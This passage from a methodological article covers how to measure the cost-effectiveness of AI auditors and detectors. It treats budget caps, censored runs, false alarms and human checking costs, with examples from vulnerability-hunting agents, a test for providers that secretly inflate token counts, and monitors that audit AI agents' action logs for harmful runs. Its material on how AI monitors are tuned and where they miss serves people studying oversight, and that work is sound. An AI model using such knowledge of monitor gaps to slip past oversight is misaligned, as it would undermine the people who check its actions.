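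For GPT-5.5, the same change in cap improved the result by only 2.6 points, with an interval from 0 to 6.0. Since the true improvement could be zero, the cost per extra detection has no upper limit. When the interval includes zero, a study should report the extra cost and the extra detections separately, with an interval for each.

The incremental cost also depends on the alternative. A user who starts with DeepSeek at the $0.80 cap could switch to GPT-5.5 instead of raising the cap. Switching costs $12.04 more and brings 21 more successes, or 57 cents per additional success. GPT-5.5 is cheaper and more successful than DeepSeek at the higher cap, so the $1.54 matters only to someone who can't switch models.

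### More budget on a defensive task

Kassianik and colleagues also tested the models on an investigation exercise from Splunk, a company that makes software for searching computer logs. The agents had to answer 31 questions about two simulated attacks. Harder questions were worth more points, wrong answers revealed hints that reduced the score, and some lookups cost money.

Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 barely changed its score, which went from 73.0% to 73.9% (the interval for the difference is −4.9 to +6.9 points). These were two separate runs, and the one with the higher cap cost less, $39.29 compared with $43.50, so the incremental cost per point is negative. A negative ratio is hard to interpret because it can mean that an option is cheaper and better, as here, or more expensive and worse. The differences here are probably due to chance.

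The higher cap had little effect because few investigations were short of money. When the researchers replayed the $2.10 run with a cap of $0.80, DeepSeek's score didn't change. They suggest that extra spending on this task often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the important evidence. Some attempts also reached a limit of 250 messages, which may have reduced the benefit of a higher cap.

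Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 93.9%, and the lowest cost per 1,000 points, $2.98. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 92.1% at $3.55 per 1,000 points. The exercise has been public since 2017, and the models may have seen the answers in training. The researchers therefore gave them the same questions without any tools, so they couldn't search the logs. Opus still scored 74.8% and Terra 39.3% when given the answers to relevant earlier questions, as they were in the full test.

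The cost of each model's investigation can be divided by the points the investigation added. Opus gained 19.1 percentage points from investigating and Terra gained 52.8. That works out at about $14.60 per additional 1,000 points for Opus and $6.20 for Terra, so the ranking reverses. The calculation is rough because it leaves out the small cost of the runs without tools, and each model had only one of those runs. Still, it shows that a detector can look efficient because it can already give the right answers without investigating.

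### Failed runs belong in the cost

An auditor that succeeds in one run out of ten makes its user pay for the other nine as well. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) expresses this as a formula for the expected cost of one correct solution:

cost per success = C ÷ R,

where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average. An auditor that costs $2 per run and succeeds 10% of the time therefore costs $20 per success. If R is zero, the cost is infinite. This applies to Claude Fable 5 in the hacking test, since it refused all 117 attempts at a total cost of $1.64.

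The formula assumes that the user can recognise a success and stop. This is easy when a fault causes a program to crash. An auditor looking for a hidden objective in a language model may have no such signal, so its user would have to complete all the planned runs.

In Lu and Chen's ten-task comparison, OpenCode spent $8.58 for ten successes, or $0.86 per success, while Cybench spent $49.34 for five, or $9.87 per success. Cybench's cost per attempt was $4.93, half its cost per success, because five of its ten runs failed.

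Leaving out failures can also change which method looks cheaper. Lu and Chen tested OpenAI's Codex with and without AgentDiet, a tool that shortens an agent's record of its earlier work. Codex solved eight of ten tasks in each condition, and AgentDiet reduced the total cost from $21.43 to $15.94, a saving of 26%. But on the seven tasks that Codex solved in both conditions, AgentDiet increased the cost by 10%. The saving came from the other three tasks, which Codex failed in at least one condition.

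The full total indicates what a user will pay for a set of tasks whose outcomes nobody knows in advance. AgentDiet didn't make the seven shared successes cheaper. Each condition had only one run per task, so chance could explain much of either result.

The cost of a failed attempt depends on when the researchers stop it. Lu and Chen set a two-hour limit. With four hours, some of the failed Cybench attempts might have succeeded, and the rest would probably have cost more. Cost per success should therefore be reported with the limit on each attempt.

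### A regression with auditor, budget and difficulty

A single ratio can't describe auditors whose relative performance changes with the budget. If a study has tested each auditor at several caps, a regression can use all the results together. A suitable model for the probability P that an auditor finds a particular fault is

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = α + βX + γL + δXL + θH.

The left side is the log odds of detection, so the right side can take any value while P stays between 0 and 1. X is 0 for Auditor A and 1 for Auditor B. L is the number of times the cap has doubled from $10, so it is 0 at $10, 1 at $20 and 2 at $40. H measures how hard the fault is to find.

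The coefficient β is the difference between the auditors at $10, γ is A's gain from each doubling of the cap, and δ is how much more B gains from each doubling than A does. XL is called an interaction term. Without it, the model would force the difference in log odds between the auditors to be the same at every budget. Suppose α = −0.4, β = −0.8, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.4. For a fault of average difficulty (H = 0), the model then gives these detection rates:

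| Cap | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | 23% |
| $40 | 60% | 60% |
| $160 | 77% | 88% |

Auditor A is better below $40 and auditor B is better above it. In a model without the interaction, one auditor would appear better across the whole range.

The difficulty term matters when the auditors or caps were tested on different faults. The researcher can use a measure of difficulty chosen before the audit, such as the size of the program or the time a human expert needed. If every auditor has tried every fault, the model can instead estimate a separate difficulty for each fault. Either way, repeated runs on the same fault are not independent evidence, so the margins of error should allow for this.

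In the original comparison, auditor A ran only with a $10 budget and auditor B only with a $30 budget, so no regression can separate the effect of the auditor from the effect of the money. Each auditor needs to be run at two or more budget caps, and the caps should cover the same range for both.

### Why the model should use the cap

Putting actual spending into the regression instead of the cap can make a useful increase in budget look harmful, because auditors tend to spend more on harder cases.

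Suppose an auditor checks 200 programs, each with one planted fault. Half of the faults are easy to find and half are hard. The auditor checks every program once with a cap of $2 and again, from a fresh start, with a cap of $10.

| | $2 cap | $10 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy faults | Spends $1 on each, finds 90 | Spends $1 on each, finds 90 |
| 100 hard faults | Spends $2 on each, finds 10 | Spends $10 on each, finds 40 |
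| Total | $300, 100 faults found | $1,100, 130 faults found |

Raising the cap increases the detection rate from 50% to 65%. Among the same 400 runs, those that actually cost $1 found 90% of their faults, those that cost $2 found 10% and those that cost $10 found 40%. A straight line through these results slopes downwards because the expensive runs were the ones with hard faults, not because spending more made the auditor worse.

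Including difficulty in the regression would solve the problem in this example, since the detection rate for hard faults rises from 10% to 40%. Real measures of difficulty are much less complete. An agent may spend longer on a program because its code is confusing in a way that the researcher's score doesn't capture. Even among equally hard faults, a problem remains because many agents stop as soon as they succeed, so success reduces the amount they spend.

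The researcher sets the spending cap before the run, so the target's difficulty and the auditor's success can't affect it, as long as the researcher assigns caps at random or tries every cap on every target. Medical researchers follow the same principle when they compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, including those who didn't take all of it. Comparing runs by their caps measures the effect of letting an auditor spend more, which is also what its user decides.

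The cost calculation should still use actual spending. In the example, the higher cap adds $800 in spending and 30 detections, or about $26.67 per extra fault detected, compared with an average of $3 per fault under the lower cap.

### Time to detection

In a detection rate measured with a $10 budget, a run that finds a fault after $2 counts the same as one that finds it after $9, although the earlier detection is more informative. Time-to-detection analysis also uses how much the auditor had spent when it found the fault. The "time" can be measured in money, tokens or hours.

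If a run reaches its cap without finding the fault, we know only that detection would have needed more work than the cap allowed. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving these runs out would make the auditor look faster than it is, and recording the cap as the work needed for detection would be wrong because no detection occurred.

Suppose an auditor has ten runs on one fault, five with a $5 cap and five with a $10 cap. With the $5 cap, it finds the fault in two runs, after spending $2 and $4, and reaches the cap without finding it in the other three. With the $10 cap, it finds the fault in two runs, after spending $3 and $8, and again reaches the cap in the other three. The four successful runs cost $4.25 on average, but that average leaves out the six unfinished runs.

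The Kaplan–Meier method uses all ten. At each detection, it calculates the share of runs still going that have not found the fault, and multiplies these shares together:

1. All ten runs are still going at $2, when one finds the fault, so the share without a detection is 9/10.
2. After further detections at $3 and $4, the share is 7/10.
3. Three runs stop at the $5 cap. They leave the calculation without counting as detections or as permanent failures.
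4. Four runs are still going at $8, when one finds the fault. The share without a detection becomes 7/10 × 3/4, or 52.5%.

The estimated chance of finding the fault by $10 is therefore 47.5%. Dividing the four successes by all ten runs would give 40%, because that counts the three runs that stopped at $5 as failures at $10.

The method assumes that runs that stopped would have had the same chance of success as those that continued. That is reasonable when a run stops at a cap the researcher assigned, but not when the auditor gives up. If an agent decides after $4 that a program is safe, the researcher should count the fault as missed at every budget up to the cap. Refusals should also count as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11, so treating the refusals as unfinished runs would give a success rate near 100% instead of 9.4%.

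Time-to-detection methods also correct for the shrinking number of undetected faults, because they compare the chance of finding each fault that remains. Suppose all 100 faults in the running example are equally hard to find, and each auditor has a constant chance per dollar of finding any fault it hasn't yet found. A's rate is then −ln(0.6) ÷ 10, or 0.051 per dollar, and B's is −ln(0.4) ÷ 30, or 0.031. A's rate is about 1.7 times B's, compared with 2.0 times for detections per dollar, because B spent part of its $30 searching when fewer faults were left.

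## False alarms and the cost of human checking

The running example has so far left out false alarms and any costs after the auditor delivers its reports. Someone then has to read each report and decide whether the fault is real. Extra passes usually turn up both more real faults and more false alarms, and checking them can cost far more than the tokens.

### What the extra detections cost

Suppose the codebase also contains 1,000 clean functions, and each pass of Auditor A wrongly flags 2% of them on average. One pass produces an average of 20 false alarms. The formula for detections over repeated passes also applies to false alarms, so three independent passes flag an average of 1,000 × (1 − 0.98³), or about 59 clean functions.

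If all the faults are equally hard to find, three passes also raise A's detections from 40 to 78.4. The number of reports to check rises from 60 to about 137, counting each function once even if several passes flag it. At $30 per report, checking costs $4,116 instead of $1,800, while the tokens cost $20 more. The 38.4 extra detections therefore cost about $61 each, including 52 cents for tokens. Seven more passes would find 21 more faults but also flag 124 more clean functions, and each extra fault would cost about $211.

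These figures depend on how often A repeats its mistakes. If it flags the same 20 clean functions in every pass, each extra detection from the second and third passes costs about $31. If it finds the same 40 faults every time but flags new clean functions, those two passes cost $1,184 and find no new faults. Researchers should therefore also record which clean items each pass flags.

### Two estimates from the field

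Contrast Security, which sells software security tools, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan 1.8 million lines of code, according to SC Media. The scan cost $315 in tokens and produced 3,560 findings. Contrast estimated that checking them all would cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding, if an engineer with a salary of $150,000 spent half an hour on each one.

The $128,000 is an estimate that relies on Contrast's assumption of a half hour, and a team could save money by checking only the most severe findings. Contrast replies that the severity ratings changed between runs, but it has an interest in the argument because it recommends combining AI scanners with conventional tools. Tokens can also be expensive. Contrast estimates that a full scan of the same code by several agents would cost between $43,000 and $107,000 in API charges.

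Contrast ran the same scanner three times on 50,000 lines of code. The runs agreed on only about 17% of the findings, so combining their results would leave many more reports to check.

The gap between token and labour costs was much smaller in a project by researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, they found more than 300 critical flaws in plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites, at an average of about $20 in tokens per flaw. Checking each flaw by hand took 30 to 60 minutes, or $36 to $72 of labour at the hourly rate in Contrast's estimate. The scanning took 72 hours, while checking 300 flaws would take one person 150 to 300 hours.

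The figure of $20 per flaw is rough. The project used about 222 million tokens, so $20 for each of 300 flaws is $27 per million tokens, which is more than the price of even Claude Opus 4.7's output tokens. Steven Yu, one of the researchers, also cautions that code quality varies widely among WordPress plugins and that other software might not yield flaws at this price.

### A fixed false-alarm rate

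Many detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but also flags more clean items, so a detector can improve its detection rate without getting any better at telling them apart. To compare detectors fairly, a researcher can give them all the same false-alarm rate:

1. Run each detector, at the budget it will have in the test, on clean items set aside for this purpose.
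2. Set its threshold so that it flags a chosen share of them, such as 2%.
3. Compare the detection rates on new material, and check that the false-alarm rates are still close to 2%.
4. Repeat all of this if the budget changes.

If an auditor gives no scores, the number of passes that report an item can serve as that item's score. This table shows the results of different voting rules for Auditor A, again assuming that the passes are independent and the faults are equally hard to find.

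| Passes and rule | Faults found | False alarms | Tokens | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 40 | 20 | $10 | $1,800 |
| 3 passes, one vote is enough | 78.4 | 58.8 | $30 | $4,116 |
| 3 passes, at least two votes | 35.2 | 1.2 | $30 | $1,092 |
| 10 passes, one vote is enough | 99.4 | 182.9 | $100 | $8,470 |
| 10 passes, at least two votes | 95.4 | 16.2 | $100 | $3,346 |

If the user will accept at most 20 false alarms, ten passes have to use the two-vote rule. They then find about 95 faults, compared with 40 for one pass, so the larger budget improves detection even within this limit. With the one-vote rule, ten passes would find slightly more faults but raise nine times as many false alarms as one pass.

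With three passes, the two-vote rule finds fewer faults than a single pass, because it uses hardly any of the allowance for false alarms. If the user also accepted a random third of the reports with only one vote, false alarms would rise back to about 20 and detections to about 49.

Another fair comparison fixes the number of reports the team checks. Suppose the team has time to check 60. One pass of A gives them 40 real faults. If A makes ten passes and the team starts with the reports that received the most votes, nearly all of the first 60 will be real. The extra $90 in tokens buys about 20 more faults, or $4.50 per fault, with no extra checking.

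### Voting and verification

Voting works this well in the example because A rarely makes the same mistake twice. It can't remove a mistake that the auditor makes every time, such as GPT-OSS-20b's false alarm on the repaired FreeBSD function. Voting also discards many of the faults that are hardest to detect. If each pass has a 10% chance of detecting a fault, ten passes detect it at least once 65% of the time, but at least twice only 26% of the time.

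A verification step examines each report more closely, for example by running the program and trying to trigger the flaw. In the WordPress project, such a step removed more than 80% of the false positives before the researchers saw them.

For example, suppose a verifier costs $1 per report, removes 80% of A's false alarms after three passes and wrongly rejects 10% of the real faults. The user would receive about 71 real faults and 12 false alarms, and the total cost would fall from $4,146 to $2,637. Without the verifier, the user would also receive the other eight real faults, but at an extra cost of about $193 each, which would be worthwhile only if missing a fault cost more than that.

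Verification can miss real flaws when the test environment lacks something the attack needs. Yu says his agent couldn't complete attacks that needed a working payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by text message. A verifier that rejects everything it can't demonstrate would discard such flaws, so it should pass these cases to a person.

A verifier may also leave much of the checking undone. Contrast had a panel of three models review 523 findings from Claude Opus. The panel confirmed 14.9% of them and referred 57%, or about 298, for further review. About half of the referred findings were false positives.

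### More questions with the same threshold

A provider that charges by the token can overcharge customers by secretly making its model write longer answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. The auditor sends each question in two separate requests and, in one of them, also asks for a longer answer. An honest service should write much more when asked to, but one that has already lengthened its answers has less room to add to them.

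A question scores one point if the second answer is at most about 60% longer, and two points if it isn't longer at all. The test adds up the three highest scores and raises an alarm if the total is at least 3.

A provider might inflate only some of its answers, so Chen and colleagues measured how often the test raised an alarm as the share of inflated requests went from 0 to 100%. Their detection measure, q-AUC, is the area under the curve of alarm rate against that share. This is the average alarm rate when every share counts equally, so it isn't the probability of catching any particular provider.

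Increasing the number of questions from 20 to 50 raised q-AUC from 85.1% to 94.4% and the false-alarm rate from 0.02% to 0.35%. The threshold stayed at 3, although the three highest scores out of 50 tend to be higher than the three highest out of 20, even for an honest service. Some of the 9.3-point gain in q-AUC may therefore come from the test being easier to trigger. Resetting the threshold to give both versions the same false-alarm rate would show how much the extra questions helped. Still, 0.35% is low enough for many purposes, and the larger test needs only 100 requests instead of 40.

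A provider's ordinary settings can affect the false-alarm rate more than the number of questions does. On Qwen3-32B, adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" raised the 20-question test's false-alarm rate from 0.09% to 7.3%. The same instruction caused no false alarms on the other three models, so a threshold that works for one honest service may not work for another.

Chen and colleagues also tested 15 commercial services, and seven triggered the alarm. Six scored exactly 3, so a threshold of 4 would have flagged only one. Even with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, 15 honest services would produce only about one alarm on average. But the tested services advertised OpenAI models, whereas the researchers had measured false alarms on open models from other companies. The researchers don't treat the alarms as proof of cheating.

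### Fewer false alarms but more misses

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of auditing logs of AI agents' actions. In one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited every action. In the other, a set of fixed rules, called a gate, selected suspicious actions and Claude audited only those. The researchers had used a language model to tune the gate and the audit instructions on separate runs. The test covered 81 harmful runs and 68 harmless ones.

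| | Every action audited | Tuned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 59 of 81 (72.8%) |
| False alarms | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) |
| Average tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

At the Claude Opus 4.7 prices given earlier, the gate would save about $18 in tokens over the 149 runs compared with auditing every action. It also produces 11 fewer reports, which saves another $330 if each costs $30 to check. Auditing every action therefore costs about $348 more and catches seven more harmful runs, or about $50 per extra detection. The extra auditing is worth it if a missed run would do more than $50 of damage.

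But harmful runs made up more than half of this test, and they would normally be much rarer. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and the detection rates, false-alarm rates and token use stay the same. Auditing every action would catch about nine more harmful runs than the gate and raise about 580 more false alarms. Each extra detection would cost about $2,200.

When Zhang and colleagues tuned the gate, they had to weigh these errors against each other. They chose the version with the highest value of

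detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × relative token use,

where relative token use is the number of tokens divided by the number the untuned gate used. Applied to the test results, the formula gives about 0.63 for the tuned gate and 0.56 for auditing every action. Without the token term, auditing every action would win by 0.70 to 0.67. The formula also gives one percentage point of detection the same weight as one point of false alarms, although a point of false alarms means far more reports when almost all runs are harmless.

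The reduction in false alarms is uncertain because it is a difference of four runs. On a separate set of validation runs, the tuned gate wrongly flagged 24.2% of the harmless ones. In the main test, 14 of the gate's 59 detections were runs in which Claude's safety system refused an audit request and the researchers counted the refusal as an alarm. Auditing every action also produced 14 detections that were refusals.

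The flagging threshold also affects this comparison. The system flags a run if Claude calls one action malicious or three actions suspicious. Auditing every action involves about eight audits per run, compared with 2.3 for the gate, which gives a run more chances to reach three suspicious verdicts. Without the three-suspicious rule, the gate does slightly better on both measures, detecting 51 harmful runs with three false alarms, while auditing every action detects 50 with five. The gate still uses far fewer tokens.

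### Work saved over sampling

Medical researchers measure how much human work a detector saves. For a systematic review, they may have to screen thousands of abstracts to find a few relevant studies. *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006), by Cohen and colleagues, measured the benefit of an automatic classifier by its "work saved over sampling" at 95% recall. The classifier reduced the screening work for 11 of 15 drug reviews and by at least half for three of them.

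*SWIFT-Review*, which describes a later screening tool, gives the formula as

WSS@R = (TN + FN) ÷ N − (1 − R).

R is the required recall, or detection rate, and N is the total number of items. TN and FN are the numbers of irrelevant and relevant items that nobody has to read, so the first part is the share of items left unread. The second part subtracts the share reviewers could have skipped without the tool, since reading a random 95% of the items would find about 95% of the relevant ones.

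Suppose a detector ranks 1,100 functions, 100 of them faulty, and a reviewer who starts at the top has found 95 faults after reading 330. The 770 unread functions are 70% of the total, so WSS@95% is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. A reviewer reading in random order would need to read 1,045 functions on average to find as many faults, so the ranking saves 715 checks, or $21,450 at $30 each.

The formula can also be written as

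WSS@R = (1 − π)(R − F),

where π is the share of items that are faulty and F is the false-alarm rate at the required recall. In the example, the reviewer read 235 of the 1,000 clean functions, so F is 0.235. For a given collection and recall, work saved is therefore another way to report the false-alarm rate.

Work saved over sampling is harder to compare across collections, because even a perfect ranking can't score more than R(1 − π), where R is recall and π is the share of items that are relevant. At 95% recall, the maximum is about 0.90 if 5% of the items are relevant and 0.475 if half are. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same criticism, but it gives the second maximum as 0.45 because it leaves out the relevant items that reviewers miss.

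Scores can also change between runs. In *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026), scores from identical reruns of one screening method differed by up to 0.144 on the same part of the data. A single score of 0.65 would therefore be weak evidence that a method is better than one that scored 0.60.

The measure suits a detector that can rank every log or function. It is less useful for an agent that reports 40 faults and says nothing about the rest, because a reviewer can't reach 95% recall from those reports alone. Medical reviewers aim for at least 95% to avoid biased results, according to *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies*. A code audit may need a lower target. Reviewers also can't tell when they have reached the target on new material, because the number of faults is unknown.

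Work saved counts every item equally, although one software flaw may take minutes to check and another a day. *Artificial Intelligence Resources for the Screening of Titles and Abstracts* lists an alternative, labour time saving, which is the proportion of the usual screening time that the tool saves.

The savings still have to be weighed against the misses. In *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*, an algorithm let a second reviewer skip 4,953 of 9,648 abstracts in one medical review. At one minute and $1.50 per abstract, that saved about 83 hours and $7,500. The process missed two of the 68 eligible studies, so it saved about $3,700 per missed study.

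### Benchmarks that list only known faults

A benchmark may be unable to measure false alarms. EVMbench tests whether AI agents can find vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. An agent's score is the share of listed vulnerabilities it finds. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says there is no reliable way to tell whether an agent's findings outside that list are false positives or real vulnerabilities that human auditors missed.

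Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) warn in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that agents could therefore score well by over-reporting. Their own extended evaluation has the same weakness, so its best detection rate, 47.5%, doesn't measure how much work the agent would create for its users. They give the example of an agent reporting 20 flaws, of which three are real. At $30 per report, checking them would cost $200 per real flaw. Zhou works for the security firm BlockSec, and the paper recommends keeping human auditors involved, but OpenAI describes the same scoring problem.

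The list of known faults can also contain mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells smart-contract audits, points out that public audit data often include disputed and invalid issues. An agent that correctly ignores an invalid issue would lose points for missing it.

Researchers could measure some false alarms by including repaired versions of the faulty programs, since any report of the original flaw in the repaired code must be wrong. They could also ask experts to check a random sample of the unmatched reports. If an agent made 200 such reports and experts found that 10 out of a sample of 50 were real, they would estimate that about 40 of the 200 were real, with a 95% interval from roughly 22 to 66.

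## How detection changes with budget, and how to report it

A budget curve plots the detection rate, D(b), against the budget, b. With a curve for each auditor, readers can compare auditors at any budget in the tested range, instead of only at a single budget.

### Drawing the curve

1. Choose one resource and state what it includes.
2. Choose budgets that cover the range users care about, each about double the one before.
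3. Run the auditor several times at each budget, or work out the lower budgets from longer runs or repeated passes.
4. Plot the average detection rate at each budget, with an interval.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances multiply the budget by the same factor, so budgets that double are evenly spaced. An ordinary scale up to $160 would crowd the results for $10 and $20 near the left edge. But a logarithmic scale can hide how much more the later gains cost. If every doubling finds 10 more faults, the curve is a straight line, even though each extra fault costs $1 between $10 and $20 and $8 between $80 and $160.

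Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, drew curves with the number of passes as the budget. They took 95 published vulnerabilities that AISLE's analyser had found in eight open-source projects and had ten small, cheap models look for them again. Each model made four passes with the same instructions. (They also repeated the whole experiment with an added summary of the code, which made little difference.)

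To avoid depending on the order of the passes, they averaged over every possible choice of one, two or three passes from the four. There is a simple formula for this. If c of K passes found a fault, the chance that k passes chosen at random include at least one of those c is

1 − C(K − c, k) ÷ C(K, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A fault that one of four passes found therefore counts as 0.25 of a detection at one pass, 0.5 at two, 0.75 at three and 1 at four. Adding these values for all the faults gives the curve.

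Four passes found about 12 to 20 more of the 95 vulnerabilities than one pass, depending on the model. One pass found, on average, 68% of what four passes found. These curves come from a fairly easy version of the task, because the researchers told the models which files to examine. AISLE also built the benchmark from its own discoveries, so its commercial interest matters here too.

The intervals should cover uncertainty from both the choice of faults and the variation between runs on the same faults. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 faults (68.4%) in four passes, with an interval from 58.5% to 76.9%. That interval reflects only the limited number of faults. To measure how much a four-pass result varies between runs, the researchers would need at least one more set of four passes.

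If two auditors searched the same material, it's also better to calculate an interval for the difference between their results than to check whether their separate intervals overlap. The bootstrap over programs described earlier can produce this interval at each budget.

### Crossings, targets and areas

The regression example gave invented detection rates for Auditors A and B at three caps, separate from their original results. The same formula gives the rates at caps between those three.

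| Cap | $10 | $20 | $40 | $80 | $160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| Auditor B | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 88% |

The curves cross at $40. The graph also shows the budget each auditor needs to reach a target detection rate. A reaches 50% for $20 and B for about $28, but to reach 70%, A needs about $87 and B about $59. If an auditor doesn't reach the target at any tested budget, a study should report that the auditor needs more than the highest budget tested.

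Some researchers reduce a curve to one number, the area under it, which is the average detection rate over a range of budgets. Whether A or B comes out ahead can depend on the range and on the scale of the budget axis. If we join the points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale, A averages 59% from $10 to $160 and B averages 58%. Extending the range to $320 puts B ahead, 65% to 63%. On an ordinary dollar scale, B leads 71% to 66% between $10 and $160, because half of that range lies above $85. A report that gives an area should therefore state its range and scale, and should still show the curves when they cross.

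Two methods can also differ greatly at small budgets and hardly at all at large ones. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a collection of documents was part of a language model's training data. The auditor asks the model to predict a chosen token in a document twice, with and without similar documents placed before that document. The extra documents tend to improve predictions on unfamiliar text and disrupt them on memorised text.

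The extra documents change the prediction at only about 10% of positions. An auditor that could pick only those positions would need about a tenth as many queries as one that picks at random. In practice, Lau and colleagues choose tokens that appear in the same order in the document and in the extra documents, which reduces the number of queries to about a third.

They measure success by the probability that the test rates a document from the training data as more suspicious than one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. With 16 tokens per document and three extra documents, the score was 0.74. With 64 to 100 tokens and five extra documents, it was 0.75. For a collection of 100 documents, that means 3,200 queries for the smaller test and up to 20,000 for the larger one. Simpler ways of choosing tokens caught up only at 100 tokens or more, so a study that tested only that budget could have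 concluded that the choice of tokens doesn't matter. (This score isn't a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which might improve more with a larger budget.)

### Whether rankings change in practice

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four language models on three sets of questions, with seven limits on answer length, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. This table shows which model led at four of those limits and by how many percentage points. An asterisk marks leads that could easily be due to chance.

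| Questions | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,319 school maths problems | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.8 | GPT-OSS 20B, 2.6* | GPT-OSS 20B, 12.1 | GPT-OSS 20B, 3.2 |
| 500 competition maths problems | Llama 3.3 70B, 7.8 | Llama 3.3 70B, 19.4 | Llama 3.3 70B, 15.1 | GPT-OSS 20B, 3.7* |
| 198 graduate science questions | Llama 3 8B, 2.6* | Llama 3 8B, 7.6 | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.1 | GPT-OSS 20B, 1.0* |

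The leader changes on all three sets, but the evidence is strong only for the school maths problems. On the competition problems, the leader changes once, with a lead that isn't statistically significant. On the science questions, the evidence is fairly good for the change between 512 and 1,024 tokens but not for the one at 4,096.

Even on school maths, the point where the curves cross is uncertain. Linear interpolation between the results at 256 and 512 tokens puts it at about 460 tokens, but the lead at 512 could be chance, so the crossing could be anywhere between 256 and 1,024.

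Some of the changes occur because answers cut off by the limit counted as wrong. At 4,096 tokens, the limit still cut off 59.7% of Qwen-3 32B's answers to the science questions, compared with 0.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's. On the competition problems, GPT-OSS 20B led overall at that limit, but Qwen-3 32B led on the problems where all four models had finished. Auditors have the same problem when a cap stops them before they've written their report.

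Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that models lost a correct answer under a higher token limit on up to 25.8% of the questions, or 19.1% counting only finished answers. They attribute this to overthinking, which is doubtful because the limit only cuts the text off and they set the models to always choose the most likely token. A model that finishes within 512 tokens should therefore write the same answer with a limit of 1,024. The changes among finished answers more likely come from small variations in how the provider ran the model. If so, a difference of a few points between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference, even with supposedly deterministic settings.

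*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro as an agent at all three levels of reasoning effort tested. The models attempted 161 practical tasks, such as coordinating work across several online services, and the score is the share of tasks a model completed in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3% at low effort, 34.2% at medium and 55.9% at high, a gain of 23.6 points. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2%, a range of 3.7 points.

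This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because GPT-5.4's lead shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. Ye and colleagues warn that Gemini's gain is large enough that it could change Gemini's rank among other models. In their main test of 14 models, all at their highest effort, Gemini came seventh on these tasks, but it would have come thirteenth with its low-effort score.

Neither experiment tests auditors. Peng and colleagues come closer. They repeated EVMbench, which tests how well models find flaws in smart contracts, but they varied reasoning effort rather than a spending cap. This table shows how many flaws two OpenAI models found at each effort level. The last row uses 22 real attacks that happened after the models were released, so the models can't have learned about them in training.

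| Model and material | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 120 older flaws | 29 | 31 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 120 older flaws | 33 | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 22 new attacks | 12 | 10 | 13 | 11 |

More effort seems to help GPT-5.2 a little. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the older flaws at low effort and on the new attacks at high effort. Most configurations had only one run, so much of this may be noise. On the older flaws, GPT-5.2 trailed GPT-5.3-Codex at low effort and led it at the other three levels, but by at most seven flaws out of 120.

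The material also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 came first of 26 configurations on the older flaws and first of eight on the new attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools came second on the older flaws but last on the new attacks, detecting six of 20. The 95% interval for that detection rate is about 15% to 52%, so chance may explain part of the fall.

These results suggest that a clear leader can stay ahead across budgets and materials, but closely matched systems may rank differently at an untested budget.

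### Dominated options

An option is dominated if another finds at least as much, spends no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. Someone who cares only about how much is found and how much is spent can discard dominated options. The remaining options form a frontier, along which finding more always requires spending more.

In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Snyk's conventional scanner, which checks code without running it (static application security testing, or SAST), and several AI tools on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. They work for Snyk, which sells the scanner. A report counted only if it gave the correct type of flaw and its location to within two lines.

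This table covers five of the AI configurations. The total costs are calculated from the published figures, and the last column compares each configuration with the one above it.

| Configuration | Vulnerabilities matched | Total cost | Cost per extra match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | $21 | – |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 73 | $39 | $0.65 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5, medium effort, plus the Snyk scanner's findings | 80 | $57 | $2.60 |
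| Claude Code with Opus 5, extra-high effort | 85 | $165 | $21 |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | $745 | Dominated |

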